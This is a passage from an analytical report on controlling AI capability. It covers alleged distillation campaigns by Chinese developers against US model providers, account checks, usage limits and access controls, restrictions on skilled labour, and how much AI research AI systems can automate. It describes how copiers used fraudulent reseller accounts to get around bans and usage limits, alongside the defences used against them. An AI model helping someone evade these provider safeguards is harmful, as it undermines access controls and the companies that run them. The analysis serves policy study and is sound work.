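| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu | – | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

On 30 September, OpenAI said it had disrupted a campaign involving more than 15,000 users and had linked the campaign's core to Moonshot, according to International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation.

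Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, went further that month. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and calls distillation the core of their strategy, "not merely a supplement". But its details are unreliable. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after DeepSeek released R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1.

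The counts of exchanges are stronger evidence than the claims about what the copying achieved, because Anthropic can count requests on its own systems but usually can't see how a developer uses the answers. Nobody outside Anthropic has checked its figures or how it linked accounts to companies. Some of Moonshot's and DeepSeek's traffic also served customers, and Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of those exchanges.

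### How much capability it transfers

Distillation works for small models. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's own best model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent, according to Hindustan Times. Alibaba allegedly collected nearly 190 times that number of exchanges. But a large model that is already nearly as capable as the model it learns from has less to gain, and no public experiment has shown how much it would improve.

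Judging by the quantities involved, copied answers seem to help with the later stages of training and hardly at all with pretraining. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be about 300 billion tokens, or 2 percent of a 15-trillion-token training set. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on them would take about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP. A Chinese developer can still rent 750 H100s from one foreign data centre, and these could do that training in a week. Pretraining the same model on the full 15 trillion tokens would take 50 times as much computation.

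Anthropic, which has long supported export controls, argues that distillation at scale requires advanced chips and so strengthens the case for those controls. The calculation supports only part of this claim. Training on the copied answers takes few chips, but building a model good enough to benefit from them takes many, as does serving it to millions of users.

The copier avoids the trial and error that produced the answers. If reinforcement learning takes half of an American developer's compute and a copier could skip all of it, the copier would need half as much compute. At McGuire's growth rate for the largest training runs, that halving equals about six months of growth. The real saving is probably smaller, because the copier still has to do some reinforcement learning.

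Saif Khan of the Center for Technology and Statecraft reaches a similar figure. According to Hindustan Times, Chinese models are three to six months behind the best American ones, and Khan estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. On that estimate, distillation narrows the gap by about three to six months. It is less useful for overtaking the leader, because a model's answers can't demonstrate a skill that the model lacks.

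### The sceptics' reading

In July 2026, American officials accused Moonshot of building its Kimi K3 model on stolen technology. Researchers replied that there was no evidence for the claim, and some pointed to K3's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains "substantial" but said the company couldn't measure them precisely (Fox News, *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*).

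Sokhansanj points out that DeepSeek had far fewer exchanges than Moonshot or MiniMax in Anthropic's February figures, yet its models were among China's best. He infers that DeepSeek's copying may have been ordinary industry practice, and that nobody knows how much distillation contributes to models near the frontier.

Anthropic's September report weakens this argument without refuting it. DeepSeek's alleged traffic in two weeks of July was 80 times its total in the February report. But DeepSeek had built its reputation well before then, and the new figures don't show how much the later copying improved its models. Sokhansanj also wrote that there was no evidence of distillers obtaining a model's hidden reasoning, and that the legal case would be different if they did. Anthropic now says several distillers have obtained it.

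The American companies also have commercial reasons to call the practice theft, since distillation creates cheaper competitors. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that many people accuse the same companies of training on others' work without permission. The companies' counts may be accurate, but their commercial interest is a good reason to want an independent measurement. Sokhansanj suggests that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation carry one out.

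The effect of tighter defences in autumn 2026 is hard to isolate because the United States restricted rented chips at about the same time. If the gap widened, it wouldn't be clear which measure had caused it. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the gap could now grow to nine months, but that would be only slightly more than the average lag of seven months that Just Security gives for the period since 2023.

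### Account checks and usage limits

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. Chinese developers reach it through resellers that open thousands of accounts under false names and replace each one that Anthropic closes. A limit on usage per account would catch some campaigns and miss others. At its peak, Alibaba's alleged campaign made nearly 3 million requests a day from about 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Xiaomi's alleged campaign made only about 13 a day per account, fewer than many ordinary customers make.

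Providers therefore look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and thousands of similar prompts. Anthropic says it tries to link suspicious accounts to one organisation so that it can act against them all, and that it can demand proof of identity when it suspects resale. It also shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, which makes the answers less useful for training. The US agencies recommend that companies share information and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. Altered answers could also mislead honest customers whom a provider wrongly suspects.

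Anthropic told the press that its latest measures cut the data harvested by 90 to 99 percent, but warned that the effect may not last. Hindustan Times reports that the measures may cost Anthropic 5 to 7 percent of its revenue. A competitor with looser checks could pick up some of that business.

A company with weaker defences could attract those trying to copy AI models. DeepSeek and Moonshot reportedly turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its defences, though this claim comes from anonymous sources. Anthropic says Zhipu did something similar, giving up on the well-protected Fable model and switching to an older Claude model and another American company's model. If these reports are right, account checks work only as well as those of the least careful company with a leading model.

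Governments can help companies coordinate. Sokhansanj recommends protecting companies from antitrust liability when they share information about fraudulent accounts. He thinks copyright, patent and trade-secret law fit distillation poorly, and that breaking a provider's terms of service isn't usually a crime under the US computer-fraud law. Using false identities to regain access after a ban might be a crime. A bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in April 2026 would add sanctions, which Sokhansanj expects to punish copiers more than stop them.

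### Whether access is a better point of control

Access to a running model is easier to control than data. Only a few companies offer the best models. These companies record every request and can refuse customers or cut them off within minutes, whereas a government can't switch off a smuggled chip.

The advantage ends once the answers leave the provider's systems, because they are then ordinary data. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese developer, bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from data vendors. Buying them didn't require an account, so no account check could have stopped SenseTime.

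Releasing a model with open weights removes the control altogether. Anyone with enough chips can run, modify or distil the model, and the developer has no account to close. Anyone distilling it also gets the full output probabilities, which the original form of distillation used and which a commercial provider can withhold. The US agencies' list of Moonshot's sources includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI had released with open weights.

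Access controls can therefore protect only the capabilities that open models don't yet have. Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that open models were three to six months behind the frontier, according to Tom's Hardware. Like limits on compute, access controls can slow a rival for longer than they can keep a dangerous capability among trusted users, unless open developers also withhold it.

American developers also build products on Chinese open models, according to Hsiao (2026) in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*. Pressure on Chinese companies to stop publishing weights would therefore hurt some American ones. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* reports that Alibaba's top Qwen models have had closed weights since late 2025. If other developers do the same, open models will fall further behind and access controls will protect more.

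The surest way to prevent copying is to keep a model off the market. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5, which isn't available to the public. But a developer that withholds its best model gives up revenue that would help pay for the next one.

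## Skilled researchers and engineers

A developer's staff know many things that never appear in a model's answers or in published papers, such as which experiments failed and why. Governments have tried to control this knowledge by restricting who skilled people can work for and which borders they can cross.

### Three kinds of scarce labour

AI development needs AI researchers, engineers to run chip factories, and electricians and construction workers to build data centres. These groups can't do one another's work, so a country can have plenty of one and still lack another.

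The leading AI developers doubled or tripled their total staff every year between 2023 and 2025, according to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect. No university system expands that fast, which helps explain the enormous pay offers for top researchers. ARI reports that Chinese government programmes also recruit hundreds of leading scientists a year, offering packages with housing and signing bonuses above $400,000. ARI also thinks researchers come to the United States partly for its computing power. If so, chip restrictions may make it harder for China to attract researchers.

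Chip engineers were scarce in China before the United States restricted them. A 2020 white paper on the industry projected a shortage of about 250,000 specialists by 2022, according to RSIS (2022), a school of international studies in Singapore.

Reliable figures for data-centre trades are hard to find. The US government's AI Action Plan lists electricians and cooling technicians among its critical occupations and funds training for them. A new technician can be ready for entry-level work within a year, so this shortage should be the easiest of the three to fix.

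### The US-persons rule of October 2022

The October 2022 chip rule restricted people as well as products. From 12 October, a "US person" needed a licence to support the development or production of chips at advanced factories in China. The term covers citizens, green-card holders and foreigners living in the United States (Semiconductor Digest, 2022). The requirement also applied to work with foreign-made items (Gibson Dunn, 2022), so an American engineer couldn't avoid it by servicing a machine that the export rules didn't cover.

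This was the first time that US export controls on China had extended to people, according to Fortune (2022). The article cited an estimate that the rule could affect hundreds of executives and professionals, including founders of Chinese chip companies.

American toolmakers responded by withdrawing support staff from nearly all the Chinese factories they served, including those of SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, according to The China Project's *Your phones and cars aren’t going to work the same* (2022). Chipmaking machines need constant maintenance, so the withdrawal affected factories that were already running. Semiconductor Digest relayed reports that American employees of YMTC, CXMT and two other Chinese organisations had resigned within about a week.

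SMIC's shares fell 9.3 percent in three days, and an analyst halved his estimate of its 2023 growth, according to BNN Bloomberg (2022). Investors were reacting to the whole rule, including its limits on machines, so the fall doesn't measure the effect of losing staff.

The rule affected fewer people than expected. TechSpot's *The US is allowing some Americans to continue working* reports that Washington let some Americans keep working for Chinese chip companies. Others left the industry or had to choose between their job and their US citizenship.

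The consultancy IDTechEx predicted that Chinese companies would not be able to make advanced processors without foreign machines, software and experienced support engineers, according to I-Connect007's *The Impact of Newly Added US Sanctions on the Chinese Semiconductor Sector*. That forecast was too pessimistic, since SMIC went on to make large numbers of processors for Huawei's AI chips. Foreign suppliers also did not withdraw completely, because two American toolmakers had licences to supply CXMT.

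The staff restrictions and the machine restrictions began in the same month, and nobody has separated their effects. The loss of staff probably disrupted Chinese factories, but it didn't stop them.

### How slowly manufacturing skill spreads

Chipmaking relies heavily on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to write down. An experienced engineer may recognise from a pattern of defects which machine needs adjusting, while a new engineer has to test several.

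Making a chip takes hundreds of steps, so small differences in skill matter. Suppose there are 500 steps, and a fault at any of them ruins the chip. If each step succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, about 61 percent of chips work. If the success rate falls to 99.7 percent, only about 22 percent work. A company that copied every machine and manual could still lose most of its output until its staff had found and fixed hundreds of small faults.

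CXMT's yields of high-bandwidth memory are far below SK Hynix's, which is consistent with this. CXMT has reportedly had trouble making the vertical connections in the stacks, although it can still buy leading Japanese machines for that step. A lack of machines therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap. SMIC's case is harder to judge because the company also lacks the best lithography machines.

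The seniority of the Americans also matters more than their number. A few hundred people are a tiny fraction of a shortage of 250,000, but Evertiq reports that many chief executives, research managers and engineers at leading Chinese chip companies had US citizenship or green cards. RSIS argued that their departure might be irreversible, because some were already leaving over China's COVID restrictions.

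There is therefore a fairly strong case for restricting manufacturing skill to delay a rival. The case for relying on the restriction as a permanent barrier is weaker, because the rival's remaining staff get more practice with every year of production.

### American visa policy

US visa policy has mostly affected the supply of skilled workers in the US itself. The H-1B is the main US visa for foreign professionals. Companies enter a lottery for 85,000 places a year, while universities and some research institutions can sponsor workers outside this cap. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new H-1B petitions for workers applying from abroad.

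From 21 September 2025 to 24 May 2026, employers filed 1,212 initial H-1B petitions for workers outside the country, down 91 percent from 13,823 in the same period a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *H-1B $100,000 fee hits TCS, Infosys as consular petitions fall 91%*. Filings had already fallen 8 and 15 percent in the two previous years, but that trend explains only a small part of the drop. Business Standard's *$100,000 H-1B visa fee may have cost Trump govt $20 million* (2026) reports that employers had paid the $100,000 fee only 85 times by mid-February 2026.

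The lottery still filled every place. Registrations fell from 343,981 to 211,600, which was more than enough, because most applicants already live in the United States and didn't have to pay. The employers that cut their registrations most were generally IT-services companies that recruit abroad:

| Employer | Share of new H-1B petitions for workers abroad, fiscal 2025 | Change in lottery registrations after the fee |
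|---|---|---|
| Infosys | 89% | −91% |
| Microsoft | 47% | −32% |
| Apple | 39% | −16% |
| Intel | 16% | −49% |
| Micron | 13% | −38% |
| Amazon Web Services | 12% | −28% |

The fee can't fully explain the fall in registrations. Intel and Micron recruited few of these workers from abroad, yet cut registrations by more than Microsoft and Apple did. A new lottery that favours higher wages began in the same season, and companies may also have had fewer jobs to fill.

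Analysts disagree about whether the $100,000 H-1B fee reduced the supply of skilled workers. John Miano of the Center for Immigration Studies argues that it had little effect, because companies still got their 85,000 visas. David Bier of the Cato Institute replies that a student who changes visa status isn't a new arrival, and that the fee also affects about 50,000 workers a year at employers outside the cap (Singh, *$100,000 H-1B fee had little impact on visa numbers*). Bier's point seems stronger for AI, since universities and research institutes train and employ many of the people AI companies later hire. But the published figures cover all professions and don't show how many AI researchers stayed away.

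The fee is unlikely to deter a company that wants a particular star researcher, because it is 0.1 percent of the largest signing bonuses that AI companies have allegedly offered. But for a start-up hiring a junior engineer, it could equal most of a year's salary.

In August 2026 the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposed a broader charge of $103,265 on every H-1B petition under the cap, including those for foreign graduates of American universities. Employers would no longer be able to avoid the charge by hiring people already in the country.

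Forecasts of the fee's effect on demand differ widely. The economist George Borjas estimates that H-1B workers earn about 16 percent less than comparable Americans, which saves an employer almost $100,000 over six years. His model suggests that even a fee of $150,000 to $200,000 wouldn't greatly reduce demand. The Institute for Progress expects demand to fall by 63 to 91 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *H-1B fee shock*. Even a 63 percent drop from the latest 211,600 registrations would leave about 78,000, fewer than the places available.

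If companies can't bring workers to the United States, they may move the work elsewhere. *The Trump administration proposes $103,000 fee for H1-B visas* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites a Wharton economist who warns that the proposed fee could push jobs overseas. If that happened, the fee would increase the supply of skill in other countries.

Courts have blocked the 2025 fee for now. A federal court in Massachusetts ruled against it in June 2026. Hindustan Times' *US starts approving H-1B petitions without Trump's $100,000 fee* reports that a judge in California did the same in September because officials had skipped required rulemaking procedures. Trump has extended the fee until September 2027, but Garfinkel Immigration Law Firm's *FY 2028 H-1B Cap Season* (2026) says the government still couldn't enforce it in early December. The government is still appealing. The broader fee remains a proposal.

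### China's limits on travel

China is trying to keep its AI staff at home. Since early 2026, some founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed official approval before travelling abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials decide who needs approval by how important they are to the country, whatever their rank. China had long applied similar limits to nuclear scientists and executives of state companies.

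The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reports that in September officials began extending the requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives. A relative who stays behind gives a traveller a reason to return. Separate rules that took effect on 15 September let the authorities impose exit bans on people they consider a danger to China's industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

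These accounts of the approval system come from anonymous sources. Nobody has published the number of people affected or measured whether fewer have emigrated. The limits could also reduce China's own supply of researchers. An engineer who wants an international career may leave before becoming important enough to need permission, and Chinese researchers abroad may hesitate to return.

Beijing intervened in the sale of the AI company Manus even though it had moved from China to Singapore. After Meta bought Manus for $2 billion, Chinese authorities ordered Meta to undo the deal and reportedly barred two of the founders from leaving China.

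### Why people are hard to control

Unlike a chip, a method can be in many places at once, because an engineer can teach it to fifty colleagues and still use it. Once they know it, stopping the engineer from travelling achieves little. People can also share research ideas across borders in remote meetings, although these are a poor substitute for years of working with a machine.

Liberal states have fewer ways to prevent this. They can refuse entry to foreigners, but they generally can't stop citizens from emigrating just because their skills are valuable. The October 2022 rule restricted the work Americans could do, but someone determined to continue could give up US citizenship. The rule covered chipmaking rather than AI research, so it didn't stop an American AI researcher from joining a Chinese developer.

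China can impose stronger limits on researchers and engineers leaving the country, but it can't make them do their best work. Its approach also depends on officials recognising important researchers early enough. This is much harder than counting chips, because officials have to predict which young engineers will invent useful algorithms.

### How much research AI systems do

Controls on researchers will matter less if AI systems can do their work. Anthropic and OpenAI have published several measures of how far this has gone, which Cunningham and colleagues collect:

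| Developer | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff estimates of how much Claude increases their productivity | About fourfold, April 2026 |
| Anthropic | Lines of code merged into its software per engineer per day | About eightfold growth from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 |
| Anthropic | How often Claude made a better AI research decision than human researchers | 64% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, 50% for models from 2025 |
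| OpenAI | Share of research compute used to run models on internal coding | Hundredfold growth in the six months to July 2026 |

All of these figures come from the companies themselves, and none directly measures how much faster research is advancing. Lines of code are a particularly weak measure, because a model can write ten lines where a person would have written two. OpenAI's figure measures how much the company uses its models, not how much it benefits from them. Because a share can't exceed 100 percent, a hundredfold rise also means that coding started at less than 1 percent of research compute.

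Cunningham and colleagues say Anthropic's fourfold estimate is probably too high. A wider survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. An earlier METR study, from early 2025, found that AI made experienced programmers less productive. The trend is clearly upward, but its size is uncertain.

On problems with a clear score to improve, the models generally beat people who are given 8 to 40 hours, but they often fail at complicated debugging. A laboratory can't automate a whole project if it still needs people to find out why a training run went wrong.

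### Would the speed-up sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human staff or compute. They express capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Their rough calculation has three steps:

1. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both grown about threefold a year, so tripling the effort roughly triples the efficiency.
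2. A threefold gain in efficiency adds about seven points of capability.
3. Those seven points would have to triple research effort again to keep the loop going, which takes roughly 15 percent more effort per point.

Claude gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. If AI made no difference to productivity at the start and quadrupled it by the end, productivity rose about 9 percent per point, well below the threshold.

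Even 9 percent may be too high, because it treats staff productivity as the whole research effort. In one estimate, researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If human work also accounts for a third of research effort, and the elasticity of substitution is 1, making that work four times as productive raises total effort by only about 59 percent (4^(1/3) = 1.59), or 3 percent per point.

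But if algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, the highest estimate, while research effort triples, the threshold falls to about 7 percent per point, which is below Anthropic's 9 percent. The calculation therefore gives some evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration but can't rule one out. The returns also seem to be rising, which an average over 16 points doesn't show.

Partial automation could produce a burst of progress that soon fades. Suppose two processes each use half the compute for training, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The total compute falls from 100 units to 50.5, so overall efficiency less than doubles. Further gains depend on the process that AI hasn't improved.

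In August 2025, a panel of experts gave a median 20 percent chance that effective compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would grow three times as fast by 2029, while skilled forecasters gave 8 percent. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. His forecast is about automation, which might not bring a lasting acceleration if compute or data became the bottleneck.

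### What AI researchers would mean for chip controls

AI systems that do research run on chips. If they replaced human researchers, a country that lost half its chips would also lose about half its research workforce. It would no longer have a separate supply of human labour to make up for some of the missing compute.

The production function used earlier gives a rough idea of the difference. Let L stand for research labour alone, with C = L = 1 at the start. When people do the research, L stays at 1 after a cut in compute. When AI systems do it on the same chips, L falls with C:

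| Cut in compute | Elasticity of substitution | Fall in research output, human staff | Fall in research output, AI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 39% | 50% |
| 50% | 2 | 27% | 50% |
| 90% | 0.25 | 87% | 90% |
| 90% | 2 | 57% | 90% |

Once AI systems can do the work of researchers and engineers, the restriction reduces output more in every row, with the largest increase where people had been a good substitute for compute. The uncertain elasticity of substitution between people and compute also no longer affects the result. The change would be even larger for a country short of researchers. With L = 0.1 and an elasticity of 0.25, halving that country's compute barely reduces its output while people do the work, but halves its output once AI systems can do it.

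The real change will be smaller as long as people do part of the research. It also wouldn't extend to all skilled labour. A chip factory would still need engineers at its machines, and a new data centre would still need electricians.

Better algorithms could weaken controls on compute. If AI researchers raised algorithmic progress from a factor of 3 a year to a factor of 9, the time needed to offset a 90 percent cut in compute would fall from about two years to one. Leading developers would probably advance too, but a very large improvement could still bring a dangerous capability within reach of a developer with few chips.

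Whether the restricted country benefits depends on how the new algorithms reach it. Human researchers have often carried methods from one company to another by changing jobs. A leader that automated its research would have fewer researchers who could leave for a competitor, so it could more easily keep its discoveries secret. A rival with few chips would then have to steal the code or the model, or find the same algorithms with fewer AI systems doing research.
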